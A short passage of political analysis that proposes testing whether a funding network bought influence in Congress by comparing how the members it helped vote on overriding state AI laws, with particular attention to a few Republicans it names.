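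Votes in the new Congress, especially on overriding state AI laws, will be a better test of whether the network's money bought influence. If it did, the members the network helped should support safeguards more often than similar members it didn't help. Republicans' votes will be the most informative, because many Democrats would oppose overriding state laws anyway. But the only Republicans the network helped who could be in the new Congress are Ricketts, Maloy, Hern and perhaps Cowan, so one or two votes could change the answer.
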